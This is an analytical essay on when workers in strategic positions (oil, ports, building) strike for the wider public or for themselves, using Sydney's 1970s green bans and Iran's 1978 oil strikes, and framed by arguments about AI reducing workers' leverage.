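# When workers in key positions strike for everyone and when they strike for themselves

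## How a small group of workers can hold up a country

A strike is a collective refusal to work, meant to win a demand from an employer or a government. Most strikes stop little beyond the strikers' own work, but in oil, ports, electricity or air traffic control, a few thousand people can halt much of what everyone else does. This report examines when people in such jobs have used that power for the wider public and when they have used it for their own pay and conditions.

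Three strikes between 1978 and 1981 went very differently. In late 1978, Iran's oil workers cut off the exports that funded the Shah's government, and by February 1979 the monarchy had fallen. In August 1980, workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, Poland, reached a deal on their own demands, but a core group stayed on strike for workers elsewhere. A year later, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers struck for more pay and a shorter week, and President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them.

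### Why AI raises the question

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on artificial intelligence, argues that governments and economies treat ordinary people tolerably well in large part because they cannot run without them. A state needs people to do the work, pay the taxes and fill the army. Citizens influence a government by voting, but its dependence on them may matter more. A government that ruins or enrages its population loses revenue, soldiers and the everyday compliance on which tax collection and public order depend. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse an order. If machines do the work, earn the taxable profits and keep order, this pressure on governments weakens, even if elections continue unchanged. Strikes lose force too, since an employer who can bring in a competent AI system has less to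 fear from a walkout.

The argument has decent historical support. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, a study of labour unrest since 1870, found that workers gained bargaining power with their governments as the great powers armed against each other in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Factories and armies both needed workers, workers struck hard, and governments tried to secure their loyalty by giving them more rights. The opposite case is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and hardly needs to tax its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that rulers who depend less on their citizens also answer to them less.

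But being needed gives workers political leverage only if they can refuse to work. Slave plantations depended on the labour of enslaved people, who got no rights in return because their owners could force them to work.

A rentier state still depends on people, but on fewer of them. The Shah's government drew most of its revenue from oil, which freed it from dependence on taxpayers but made it dependent on the workers who pumped and shipped the oil. Silver, drawing on the historian Charles Bergquist, argues that in poorer countries that rely on one or two exports for foreign currency, small groups of workers in those industries, or on the docks and railways that serve them, can disrupt the whole economy.

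Something similar could happen with AI. Before machines can do everything, there may be years in which governments and companies can do without most workers but still need a few: the researchers and engineers who build the systems, the people who make the chips, and the staff who keep the data centres running. Much would then depend on whether the public could rely on those few to refuse on its behalf. No one knows how long such a period would last, or whether it will come at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of this kind, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads but collapse before the last human task has gone, so the last people in work may not have much bargaining power.

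### Position, skill and organisation

A union is an organisation through which workers bargain together, and a strike is its best-known threat. Most demands concern wages, hours or safety. In a political strike, workers want to change a government, a law or a public policy. *Understanding Strikes in the 21ST Century*, a review of American theories of strikes, lists political strikes in Europe among the notable unrest of recent years. Political strikes are harder to distinguish from strikes over pay and conditions when the state is the employer, as it was in Iran's oilfields, the Gdańsk shipyard and American control towers. A Polish welder who asked for a rise in 1980 was asking the government for it, whatever he thought about politics.

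In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguished two sources of a strike's power. Associational power comes from organising in unions, workers' parties and works councils. Structural power comes from where workers sit in the economy, and they have some of it even if they have never organised.

Silver then divided structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when employers would struggle to replace them, because their skills are scarce or unemployment is low, or when they can live for a while without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power when stopping their part of a process disrupts work well beyond it. A programmer with five job offers has marketplace power, which she can use by quitting. The operator of a port's only crane has workplace power because he can hold up the port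 by refusing to work, without leaving his job.

Workplace power lets a small group of workers hold up a country. A job or group of jobs is in a strategic position if stopping it halts much more activity than the workers themselves perform. *Workers' power under global capitalism* (Selwyn 2007) describes, for example, car factories where separate workshops each make a component for immediate assembly, which saves time and storage. If one workshop stops, the assembly line soon runs out of that component and the whole factory stops. Suppliers elsewhere then stop too, because nobody is fitting their parts.

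The idea goes back at least to John Dunlop, an American labour economist who dealt with unofficial strikes for the National War Labor Board during the Second World War. *In Search of Worker Strategy* (Moody, 2023) traces its history from Dunlop onwards. In 1949 he wrote that successful unions had grown up among workers in strategic positions, by which he meant workers who had "sheer bargaining power by virtue of location and position" rather than skill.

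The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone (1983), in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike*, tried to measure this kind of power, which he called positional. He used Italy's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to work out which industries' stoppages would cut off supplies to the most customers. According to Moody, the results surprised him because workers in the most disruptive positions earned somewhat more but were hardly more inclined to strike. Moody suggests that the threat of a strike may have been enough to raise their wages. That seems plausible, and it means that studying famous strikes could mislead, since these may well be the occasions when the threat failed. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a conference paper of August 2026, applies the measure to occupations instead of industries, which makes sense because a refinery's accountants and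 control-room operators work in the same industry but hold different positions.

John Womack, a Harvard historian of the Mexican revolution, has done the most to turn the idea into practical advice. In *Labor Power and Strategy*, a book built around a long interview with him, he argues that production is weakest wherever one technology joins another, such as at the loading dock, the rail junction, or the handover from one machine to the next. Fox-Hodess (2023), in *No Magic Bullet*, a chapter in the same book, sums up his advice to unions as concentrating on the places and times where a stoppage would disrupt production most.

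Womack applies the idea very broadly, though. He gives office janitors as an example, because a tower block soon becomes impossible to work in without cleaning and maintenance. A review of *Labor Power and Strategy* posted by PM Press (2024) objects that this dilutes the concept, since every employee is there for some economic reason. The objection is fair, but the janitors' main weakness is that the building's owner can usually find other cleaners within a few days. They may hold a strategic position of a sort, but they have little leverage, which is the ability to win a demand by threatening a loss that the other side cannot easily avoid.

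The other dispute with Womack is about organisation. He treats associational power as following from strategic position. Fox-Hodess, who studies dockworkers, began with much the same view but came to the opposite one. Ports are vital everywhere, yet dockworkers' unions are weak in countries where unions in general are weak. Colombia's dockworkers once had a powerful national union. It collapsed when the government privatised the ports in the early 1990s, and three decades later the dockworkers were still struggling for basic recognition, even though ships had to come in as before. Colombia is an extreme case, since she describes it as the most dangerous country in the world for trade unionists, but it shows that a strategic position can be worth very little to people who cannot act together.

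### What leverage depends on

If organised workers do walk out, how much they can win depends first on how much damage the strike does each day and who suffers it. A strike that costs shops and commuters a lot of money puts little pressure on an employer who loses nothing, unless the shops and commuters can put pressure on the employer themselves. The damage also depends on how much slack the surrounding economy has. Silver notes that just-in-time production, in which parts arrive only hours before a factory needs them, can make companies more vulnerable to a stoppage and gives some of the resulting power to transport workers.

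Employers and governments can also replace strikers with supervisors, soldiers, new recruits or machines, though how quickly they can do so varies a good deal. Cramton and Tracy (1998), in *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, studied more than 300 major American strikes of the 1980s and found that employers were less likely to replace strikers who were experienced, and less likely to replace anyone when the labour market was tight. Marketplace power therefore protects workplace power, because workers in a strategic position have leverage for only a month if their replacements can be trained in that time.

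Stockpiles serve the same purpose as substitutes until they run out. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) gives the example of a firm that builds up 30 days of inventory before a strike deadline. Its customers can also stockpile, which may work better because strikers can block deliveries from the firm's warehouse. Some services, such as air traffic control, cannot be stockpiled at all.

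Strikers run down their own reserves too. They live on savings, temporary jobs, payments from the union's strike fund and sometimes public money. When Cramton and Tracy wrote, strikers in New York could draw unemployment benefit after eight weeks. An employer who knows that the strike fund will run out in three weeks has a good reason not to settle before then.

The state can use coercion to shorten a strike, speed up substitution or both. It can order strikers back to work, dismiss them, arrest their leaders or send in troops. Fox-Hodess argues that governments are more likely to intervene in more strategic industries, so workers with the most technical power may also be the most vulnerable politically. Moody points to two examples from the United States. George W. Bush used federal labour law against the west-coast dockworkers in 2002, and the Biden administration stepped in to prevent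 a national rail strike. Governments find it easier to act against strikers whom the public already resents.

### A simple model

These factors fit into one comparison. Take an employer who looks only at this dispute and cares only about its cost. Let D be the damage per day with nobody doing the strikers' work, and let s be the share of that work which the employer has restored on a given day, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The employer concedes if

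cost of the demand < the sum, over the days of the strike, of D(1 − s).

Stockpiles raise s at the start, replacements raise it later, and the strikers' reserves determine the number of days. Pantsios and Polachek (2017) describe an older version of this idea, the economist John Hicks's "concession curve", which plots the highest wage an employer would offer to avoid a strike of a given length. The curve rises with the expected length of the strike and then flattens, because a high enough wage would itself bankrupt the firm.

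An invented example shows how much depends on s. Suppose D is 100, the strikers can hold out for 30 days, and their demand would cost the employer 1,000.

| Invented case | Loss over 30 days | Outcome of a demand costing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No substitution | 3,000 | Won |
| 80 per cent of the work restored from the first day | 600 | Lost |
| 80 per cent restored, but only from day 11 | 1,400 | Won |
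| A stockpile covers the first 25 days, nothing after that | 500 | Lost |

The position is equally strategic in every row, but the employer can work around it faster in some rows than in others. The losing strikes could win by lasting longer, though only up to a point. With 80 per cent of the work restored from the start, the loss passes 1,000 only after 50 days. In the stockpile case, a 40-day strike would cause a loss of 1,500 and win.

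Both sides can foresee how conditions will change during a strike, so the later conditions affect the wage even if the strike never lasts that long. In Cramton and Tracy's model, with a three-year contract, an interest rate of 10 per cent and conditions that change after 30 days, the conditions after day 30 get 97 per cent of the weight in setting the wage at the outset. A month's stock therefore protects an employer much less than it seems to, provided that the strikers can credibly last longer than a month.

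Even when both sides can do the sum, strikes happen because the firm knows what it can afford and the union does not, Cramton and Tracy (2003) argue in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*. Every firm would like to plead poverty, so a firm that really cannot pay much has to prove it by sitting through a strike. In their 1994 model, which uses figures chosen to resemble American contract talks, strikes last longer on average when the losses grow over time, so a long strike is no sign that the strikers were weak. If a strike destroys a quarter of the value of the work throughout, the average strike lasts 32 days. If the loss falls to 5 per cent after a month, for example because replacements have arrived, the average drops to 7 days. If it jumps to 75 per cent because the stockpile has run out, the average rises to 61 days.

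### Why the wage claim is easier to win

The strikers may instead want to remove a ruler, who values his office at, say, 50,000. If the strike costs him 100 a day, with no substitution, it would have to last 500 days before leaving became cheaper than holding out. A wage claim of 1,000 would be worth paying after ten days. A ruler who faces both demands from the same workers will therefore usually try to pay the wage claim and keep his office, and he can afford to pay generously.

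The same arithmetic works against the strikers' allies. Suppose, in the same invented country, that teachers and textile workers have walked out alongside the oil workers. Their strike does damage of only 5 a day, and their demands would cost 500. Over 30 days the oil workers can inflict a loss of 3,000 and the others a loss of 150. Meeting everyone's demands would cost the government 1,500, well below the 3,150 it stands to lose, so together they could all win. But the government would do better to pay the oil workers their 1,000 and lose 150 by sitting out the rest of the strike, for a total of 1,150. This is a separate settlement, a deal that satisfies the strategic group alone and leaves its allies without its support. Both parties can easily accept it, because it saves the government money and gives the oil workers everything they asked for themselves. The oil workers would need a reason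 outside this calculation to turn it down, such as loyalty, conviction or a suspicion that the government will take the money back once the others have stopped striking.

Something similar happens inside single companies. Moody quotes the labour historian Nelson Lichtenstein on the wave of unofficial strikes at General Motors after the car workers' union won recognition there in 1937. The strikes brought immediate gains to workers in strategic positions, but they could destroy solidarity among the rest, especially when a strike in one department led to layoffs in another.

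The model leaves out a good deal, and precedent is probably the most important omission. A government that bargains with twenty unions and pays one of them 1,000 can expect similar demands from the other nineteen, so it may sensibly refuse even if refusing costs 3,000. Cramton and Tracy acknowledge a similar gap in their own model, which covers one negotiation in isolation and applies best to private firms. The model also leaves out the law. Where a strike is illegal, a concession rewards lawbreaking, and a government may find that harder to defend than the disruption. Where the law forbids an employer to replace strikers, s stays low however many people want the jobs. Pride can also prolong a strike. A president who has promised on television never to give in will accept large losses to keep the promise, and strikers he has insulted may stay out long after it stops making financial sense.

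## Narrow demands, broad demands and the public interest

A sectional demand is one whose benefits go mainly to the workers who make it, the standard example being a pay rise. A government that wants to split a strategic group from its allies will usually offer to meet a demand of this kind. The intended benefits of a broad demand go mainly to people outside the group, as when railway workers strike for a higher state pension. The classification depends on who would gain if the government agreed, whatever the strikers' motives, so the pension demand is still broad even if the railway workers' leaders mainly want to improve the union's reputation.

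The public interest is what benefits the population as a whole, and it is distinct from both narrow and broad demands. Nurses who ask for more staff on each ward want lighter work for themselves, but a better-staffed ward may also be safer for patients, so a narrow demand can serve the public. The American air traffic controllers of 1981 made a similar argument about tired controllers. Dockworkers might refuse to unload cheap foreign grain in order to help the country's farmers, which is a broad demand but raises the price of bread for everyone. A strike to bring down an elected government can also be broad, even if half the country wants the government to stay.

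Arguments about selfish strikes often confuse three questions: who gains from the demand, whom the strikers consulted, and whom the stoppage harms. A strike for higher pensions could leave pensioners without heating for a month, and the strikers may never have asked them whether the increase was worth it. Strikers have a mandate from pensioners only if the pensioners authorized them through a vote or another accountable procedure, and a ballot of union members doesn't meet that test. Even a vote of all pensioners would leave out the taxpayers who fund the pension.

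### Are unions sectional by nature?

Selig Perlman, a labour economist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that unions were at their best when they kept to sectional demands. In *A Theory of the Labor Movement* (1928), he argued that manual workers believe there are never enough jobs to go round, and want their union to control the jobs that exist, including who gets them and on what terms. He called this job-conscious unionism. He believed that plans for remaking society came from intellectuals, whom unions did well to keep at a distance. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1954) similarly described American workers as having joined unions less from class consciousness than from a belief in free association and collective self-help.

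Lenin (1902) had made much the same observation a generation earlier and drawn the opposite conclusion. In *What Is to Be Done?*, he wrote that workers left to themselves develop only "trade union consciousness", the conviction that they must combine in unions, fight employers and press the government for labour laws. He thought socialists would have to bring them anything more ambitious from outside. His distinction differs from the one between sectional and broad demands. A union's campaign for a legal eight-hour day is broad because the law would cover millions of people who have never joined the union, but Lenin would still have called it trade-union politics.

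Allan Flanders, a British scholar of industrial relations, thought that unions had always had two faces, "sword of justice" and "vested interest". In *Management and Unions* (1970), he argued that a union inspired loyalty and persuaded its members to make sacrifices by acting as a sword of justice, so justice was not a luxury for unions that had already won their wage claims. He thought a union that the public saw as just a vested interest would have only its own power to protect it. If he was right, workers in key positions who take a separate settlement may get no help when the government later turns against them.

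By 1978 the historian Eric Hobsbawm, a communist, thought that British unions were becoming more sectional even as they became more militant. In *The Forward March of Labour Halted?*, he complained that a group's strength now often lay in the inconvenience it could cause the public instead of the loss it could inflict on an employer. Most of that public were other workers, who had to sit through the power cuts. Hobsbawm was describing strategic positions, and he objected mainly that stoppages hurt the public, which they would have done even when he approved of the demand.

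In *The Choices Before Labour*, Coates replied that labour movements acquire wider ambitions only after they have proved they can defend their own members. Actions that begin as narrow self-defence can take on a larger meaning if the people involved share larger aims. On this view, a union with a long record of successful wage claims may still help others, and that record may even be a precondition for doing so.

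### Olson's arithmetic

The American economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to expect bad behaviour from small groups that has nothing to do with their political consciousness. His argument in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) rests on how much of the damage a group suffers itself. Suppose that a group receives a share f of national income, and that it can win an amount G for itself by doing something that reduces national income by L. If the loss falls evenly on everyone, the group bears fL of it. The group comes out ahead as long as

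G > fL, or equivalently L < G/f.

A group with 1 per cent of national income bears only about 1 per cent of the losses it causes, so it profits from any gain that costs society less than 100 times as much. A group with half of national income profits only if the cost to society is less than twice its gain. Olson called a group this large an encompassing organisation, meaning one that bears much of the harm it causes. Such a group is more careful but can still do harm, since it would profit from taking 1 unit of income for itself at a cost to the country of 1.9 units.

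Groups in strategic positions tend to be much smaller than 1 per cent of the economy. For a group with a hundredth of 1 per cent, the ratio is 10,000. By the same arithmetic, small groups have less incentive to do good. If a group with a share f of national income spends C on something that raises that income by B, it gets back only fB, so a selfish group with 1 per cent would spend the money only if B were more than 100 times C.

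The obvious objection is that Olson assumes members care only about income. He had himself conceded, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), that his theory was a poor guide to lobbies that act for people other than their own members. The concession matters a great deal, because even slight concern for outsiders changes the result. Suppose that the members of the 1 per cent group count a dollar lost by an outsider as a loss of five cents to themselves. Outsiders lose the G that the group takes from them as well as 99 per cent of L, so the group now goes ahead only if

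G − 0.01L > 0.05(G + 0.99L),

which works out at L less than about 16 times G. A purely selfish group would need about 6 per cent of national income to show the same restraint. So it matters less whether workers in strategic positions are saints than whether they care about other people at all, and whether they act on it when it costs them something.

### The green bans

Builders' labourers in Sydney provide some evidence. In 1970 a construction boom put them in a good position to bargain. The Conversation's *Bondi Pavilion green ban* reports that new building approvals across Australia rose from A$1.7 billion in 1966 to A$2.9 billion in 1971. The New South Wales branch of the labourers' union, the Builders Labourers' Federation, had about 11,000 unskilled and semi-skilled members, and its secretary, Jack Mundey, was a communist. In May 1970, according to the Australian Greens' *Green Bans*,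 the branch's executive adopted the principle that workers could insist that their labour not do harm.

Residents of Hunters Hill, a wealthy suburb on the harbour, soon gave them a chance to apply it. The developer A.V. Jennings wanted to build luxury houses on Kelly's Bush, one of the harbour's last undeveloped patches of bushland. Most people in Hunters Hill had little to do with the labour movement, as Jacobin's *The Sydney “Green Bans” Show How We Can Transform Our Cities* (2021) points out, but a committee of local women asked the unions for help after getting nowhere with the local and state governments. The National Museum of Australia's *First green bans* explains that the unions would not act without local support, so they first required a public meeting. More than 600 people came, and the branch imposed its ban on 17 June 1971. *Taming the concrete jungle* (Thomas, 1973), the union's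 own account, adds that the unions threatened to leave Jennings's other Sydney projects unfinished. Jennings eventually sold the land to the council, and in 1983 the state government reserved it permanently for the public.

On Olson's reasoning, the labourers should have stayed out of the dispute. Sydney had about three million people, so 11,000 labourers would have received roughly one part in 270 of any benefit that spread evenly across the city, and they probably got much less than that from a park in Hunters Hill. A selfish union would have acted only if the ban's total benefit was several hundred times its cost to the members. But that cost was probably low, because a labourer who turns down one site during a boom can usually find work on another, whereas a striker loses his whole wage. The bans are good evidence that the members cared somewhat about other people, but weaker evidence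 that they would have given up much for them.

It is harder to say whether they disprove Lenin. Meredith Burgmann, who took part in the campaign, argued in her 1981 thesis, *A new concept of unionism*, that the branch overcame the limits Lenin had seen in trade unions. A Leninist could reply that the wider aims did come from outside, because about a hundred of the branch's most committed activists belonged to the Communist Party. I think that stretches the meaning of "outside" a long way, though, because most of the branch's officials had spent years as building workers.

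The labourers also had help from a union in a stronger position. Members of the Federated Engine Drivers' and Firemen's Association drove Sydney's bulldozers, and in *Green Bans Forever* Hogg considers them instrumental in preventing demolition. The state government planned a A$500 million redevelopment of the Rocks, the site of the first British settlement in Australia. In January 1972, Thomas recounts, the redevelopment authority sent in bulldozers despite the labourers' ban. About 30 residents, mostly women, sat down in front of the machines and called the unions. The drivers joined the ban, and the bulldozing stopped.

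### Requests, votes and results

Thomas insists that the union imposed these bans only when residents or other concerned people asked for them. Many requests came from residents' groups, and others from the National Trust, a heritage organisation. Members often voted at branch or site meetings. Hogg reports that 800 labourers voted in September 1973 to continue supporting residents and conservationists and to demand more control over what they built. They made up about 7 per cent of the membership, which was a respectable turnout for a meeting, though it was not a ballot of the whole branch.

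The branch could also change its mind. It banned the demolition of the oldest house in Bathurst, a country town, then inspected it with the National Trust, the developer, the council and local residents. The house turned out to be in poor condition, and a branch meeting lifted the ban in March 1974.

The union's officials were unusually accountable to the members. In *Much more than green bans*, a sympathetic history, the sisters Meredith and Verity Burgmann (2011) describe how officials earned a labourer's wage and had to return to labouring after six years at most. They say that Mundey did so in early 1974. In *On the Defeat of the NSW Builders' Laborers*, a critique by a fellow communist, Taft (1975) says that Mundey never did.

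Burgmann and Burgmann count more than 40 bans, which by their estimate had stalled A$5 billion of development by 1975. Hogg puts the value at A$3 billion. The Commons Library's *Green Bans Timeline* lists 54 bans, but it includes those by allied unions and appears to list a few twice. The dollar figures measure the building work held up and are a poor guide to what the public gained or lost.

The bans helped to stop several expressways, one of which threatened 1,180 homes in a single municipality, and kept an underground car park away from the Botanic Gardens. In Woolloomooloo, an old inner-city district, two-thirds of the new homes came under rent control. The bans perhaps served the public most clearly in Centennial Park, where the state government wanted to build a sports complex for an Olympic bid. An architect the government appointed to review the plan recommended Homebush instead,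 where Sydney held the 2000 Olympics. Some bans failed. Developers eventually demolished the Regent Theatre, and the campaign in Victoria Street, near Kings Cross, saved some of the old buildings but not the cheap housing.

### Who asked and who paid

Even when workers demanded a park or cheap housing, which seem to serve everybody, the people who benefited were often different from those who paid. Four of the bans on the Commons Library's list show how much both groups could vary.

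| Ban | Main intended beneficiaries | Who asked for it | Who stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's Bush | Local residents and other users of the bushland | A residents' group, after a public meeting | The developer and people who wanted to buy the houses |
| Helen Keller House | Neighbours and people who valued old buildings | Local residents | The Royal Blind Society, which wanted to redevelop the site to raise income |
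| Waterloo | People already living there | A residents' group | People who needed the public flats planned for the site |
| New houses for doctors | Patients who would benefit from universal health care | A meeting of the union branch | Doctors who opposed the government's health plan |

All four demands were broad. The Kelly's Bush ban had a local mandate, though not one from the rest of Sydney. A residents' group supported the Waterloo ban, but people waiting for public housing had no obvious part in the decision. The residents proposed other forms of low-cost housing, so the ban might not have reduced the supply in the end. The ban on doctors' houses benefited the widest group of people, but union members decided on it at a meeting.

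Many critics thought that no union should make such decisions. Hogg, who studied the newspapers of the time, found much more hostility than earlier historians had suggested. The *Sydney Morning Herald* argued that people who disliked a development should vote against the government that approved it. Mundey replied that democracy had to mean more than voting every three or four years.

The critics had a point, since 600 residents at a meeting do not speak for three million people. But the official channels were weaker than the critics implied. The state government had replaced Sydney's elected council with three commissioners for a time. Thomas also quotes a letter from the economist Neil Runcie and the novelist Patrick White about a development beside Centennial Park that residents had opposed in two council polls.

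Even the union's usual allies did not always agree about what the public needed. In 1973, the National Trust supported a A$20 million scheme for part of Victoria Street, but the local residents' group opposed it because it contained no low-cost rental housing. The union sided with the residents and kept its ban, which let the developer present himself as the victim of a small minority. Both the Trust and the residents could plausibly claim to be acting for the public. The Trust cared mainly about the character of the street, while the residents wanted poorer people to be able to stay.

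The harm the bans did is easier to judge. The *Herald* said that they put labourers out of work. Runcie and White answered that developers could spend the money on other projects, and that if jobs did disappear, this made the union's conduct more selfless. Their first point is convincing in a boom. Hogg even found building experts who welcomed the bans because they eased a shortage of materials.

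In late 1973, the Master Builders Association locked the labourers out to force the union to drop the bans, arguing that it should concentrate on wages and conditions. This was the opposite of the complaint from those *Herald* readers who suspected the union of self-interest. A judge in the national arbitration commission ended the lockout on the ground that green bans were not an industrial matter. The employers' concern for the labourers' wages is hard to take seriously, since Burgmann and Burgmann report that wages rose substantially in real terms between 1970 and 1974. Coates's argument fits this record well, because the branch was winning gains for its members while acting for other people.

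### How the bans ended

The union's own federal secretary, Norm Gallagher, finally broke the branch. He had imposed similar bans in Melbourne and gone to jail over one of them, but he belonged to a rival, Maoist communist party. In 1974 he took over the New South Wales branch and expelled Mundey and other leaders. Murphy (2026), in *Norman Leslie (Norm) Gallagher (1931–1999)*, attributes the takeover to the feud between the parties and to Gallagher's wish to regain the union's legal registration in the state, which he needed for his fight with another building union. Reason in Revolt, an archive of Australian radical history, says that employer groups funded him. The old branch ceased to exist on 24 March 1975. By then the economy was weakening and governments were expanding heritage law. The Conversation's *Our cities owe much of their surviving heritage to Jack Mundey* counts both among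 the reasons the bans declined.

Meredith Burgmann thought defeat was almost inevitable, because a revolutionary union in a country that was not having a revolution could only lift its bans or collapse, especially when the other building unions would not support it. Taft disagreed. He thought the leaders had brought much of it on themselves by neglecting those unions, and by breaking rules and keeping careless accounts that Gallagher could use against them. He was particularly annoyed that Mundey dismissed the objection that stopping a job also affected the plumbers.

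Taft's account is more persuasive, partly because the branch's executive had seen the same problem. According to a biographical essay in Obituaries Australia, the executive told its officials in May 1973 to end their self-imposed isolation from other unions, but only a few did so, and only for a while. The labourers had consulted the residents of Hunters Hill very carefully, but they made much less effort with the plumbers, whose support they needed when Gallagher arrived.

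## How Iranian oil workers moved from pay claims to politics, 1978–79

Iran's oil workers began 1978 with demands on their own behalf and ended it trying to bring down the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. Demonstrators, many of them supporters of the exiled cleric Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, had been marching against the Shah since January, but he had stayed in power. The historian Peyman Jafari argues in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (2018) that the oil strikes of September 1978 to February 1979 paralysed the state, which the marches could not do. He wrote the first detailed history of the strikes, using newspapers, strike leaflets, files from the Shah's secret police (SAVAK) and interviews with 20 oil workers. Most of the workers he quotes took an active part, so their accounts reflect the organisers' views better than those of more cautious colleagues.

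### A claim for housing

The oil workers' movement started with a demand for help with rent. On 8 July 1978, a secret committee of seven workers at the Tehran refinery wrote to the state oil company and gave it two months to solve their housing problems. They said rents had quadrupled that year and asked for an allowance to make up the difference. When the deadline passed on 8 September, about 200 workers and their families, some 700 people in all, put up tents in the refinery's car park.

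On the same day, soldiers opened fire on demonstrators in Zhaleh Square, in the east of Tehran, and killed 79 people by the count Jafari uses. The government had announced martial law at six that morning, but many people in the square had either not heard or decided to come anyway. Late the next evening, two tanks and dozens of soldiers arrived to clear the tents. On 10 September, 500 of the refinery's 1,500 employees went on strike, and several later said that the shooting was part of the reason. The strikers were blue-collar workers, and the refinery kept running because the white-collar staff, who ran the control rooms, stayed at work.

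Strikes then spread to Khuzestan, the south-western province that produced most of Iran's oil. SAVAK counted 21 there between 17 and 26 September, involving about 11,000 workers. Jafari also cites an estimate of 30,000 strikers by 24 September, which includes Tehran. Nearly all the strikers wanted something for themselves. One contractor's workers had not received their August wages, and the cleaners at the Abadan refinery wanted a pay rise and the right to company houses. The American embassy reported that blue-collar workers in the oilfields had drawn up 48 demands, headed by a 50 per cent pay rise.

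The government quickly agreed to pay more. In early October, the oil company doubled the daily food allowance at Abadan, raised a workplace bonus and announced new housing allowances. Most of the strikes were short and ended as soon as the company made an offer. The government also gave 900,000 civil servants a 25 per cent rise, at a cost of $1.5 billion a year. These concessions encouraged other workers to make claims, and on 5 October more than 50,000 other government employees walked out for higher pay and better benefits.

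### Soldiers in the refinery

Abadan had the largest refinery in the world, and its workers were slow to join the strikes. Many of the older workers believed in patient union bargaining, and SAVAK and the company watched the town closely. A striker in Tehran sent one Abadan worker a headscarf to suggest that the men there were behaving like women.

In August, arsonists had already set fire to the town's Rex Cinema and killed more than 400 people. Jafari writes that much of the evidence points to Islamist militants, so the Shah's opponents were probably responsible, but most Iranians blamed SAVAK, his secret police. The fire was one of the events that turned the oil workers against the Shah. Organisers could now tell their colleagues that even small grievances came from a state prepared to burn its own citizens.

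The Abadan strike began over pay. On 7 October, young white-collar workers in the refinery's supply depots held a two-hour sit-in to demand a pay rise, company houses and a new system of job grades, and gave the management a week to reply. The management did not reply, and when about 80 of the workers gathered again on 14 October, soldiers and SAVAK officers arrived within an hour and arrested eight. Two days later, the workers in the central workshop went on strike. One speaker complained that an employee with thirty years' service could not bring a match into the refinery, but soldiers could walk in with rifles. The head of the refinery offered to accept 18 of the strikers' 74 demands, but they replied that they would stay out until the humiliation ended.

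The strikers still did not see their strike as political. On 18 October, they cut their demands to five: a 12.5 per cent rise, a cash payment, food rations for white-collar families, the dismissal of the general in charge of the refinery's guards, and the prosecution of the soldiers who had entered the refinery. One white-collar striker told a newspaper that they had no political goal. He may well have been sincere, but the last two demands were much harder for the Shah to meet than the first three. The Shah could pay for rations with the revenue from a few hours' oil exports, but he might have lost the army's loyalty if he had prosecuted soldiers for obeying orders.

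Two events elsewhere pushed the strikers further towards politics. In Ahwaz, the provincial capital and administrative centre of the oilfields, white-collar staff stopped work on 18 October, mainly in support of striking teachers. On 21 October, workers at an oil depot just outside Tehran struck for a couple of hours. Drivers crowded the city's petrol stations until midnight, even though the radio had announced a settlement at 8.42 that evening. The shortage was front-page news the next day. Jafari thinks this brief stoppage taught oil workers how much power they had.

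The oil company's chairman, Houshang Ansari, came to Abadan on 22 October to negotiate, and the workers elected nine representatives to meet him. The company granted the 12.5 per cent rise, the cash payment and the rations, but refused to dismiss the general or punish the soldiers. A strike leader later told Jafari that the leaders had put the offer to the workers, "but we hoped they would refuse", because the leaders wanted a revolution. The workshop went back on strike on 28 October. The refinery workers' demands had changed a great deal since July.

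| Date in 1978 | Refinery | Pay and conditions | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Tehran | A housing allowance | None reported |
| 18 October | Abadan | A 12.5 per cent rise, a cash payment, food rations | Dismissal of the guards' commander, prosecution of the soldiers |
| 28 October | Abadan | A 70 per cent rise, better pensions, more holidays, genuine unions | An end to martial law, release of political prisoners, acceptance of the teachers' demands, punishment for the cinema fire |
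| 5 November | Abadan | All the oil workers' earlier claims | An end to martial law, release of political prisoners, abolition of SAVAK, prosecution of corrupt officials and of those responsible for recent killings, help for the teachers |

The workers kept their pay claims when they took up political ones. The first of the 27 items on their list of 28 October concerned martial law, but they also asked for a much larger pay rise than the company had just granted.

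### The Ahwaz list

White-collar staff in Ahwaz went furthest. In late October, they formed an association and presented eleven demands:

- an end to martial law
- full solidarity and cooperation with the striking teachers
- the unconditional release of all political prisoners
- Iranian control and staffing of the oil industry
- the use of Persian in all communications
- the departure of all foreign employees
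- an end to discrimination against women in the industry
- the implementation of a new law on workers' housing
- support for the production workers' demands, including the dissolution of SAVAK
- the punishment of corrupt senior officials and ministers
- reduced manning schedules for offshore drilling crews.

Oil workers also called for an end to exports to Israel, which got about 60 per cent of its oil from Iran, and to South Africa, which got about 90 per cent.

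Some of these demands were clearly broad, since ending martial law or releasing prisoners would have done little for the oil staff in particular. Others, such as the demand about drilling crews, served the oil workers' own interests. The demand to expel foreigners did both. Many Iranians resented foreign control of their oil, and Iranian engineers and managers also wanted the senior posts that Americans and Europeans held.

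Ansari told the association that he could discuss only its economic demands. Its representatives replied that the political ones mattered most to them, so the talks broke down. Ansari was probably telling the truth about his powers, since the head of an oil company could not abolish the secret police. Strikers who insisted on its abolition were in effect refusing to bargain with their employer.

Workers in Abadan disagreed sharply about how political to be. On 29 October, some brought placards against martial law to a meeting, and others tried to pull them down. The two sides nearly fought before the first group agreed to put the placards away for the sake of unity. On 4 November, the majority at another meeting decided to concentrate on economic demands, again to avoid a split.

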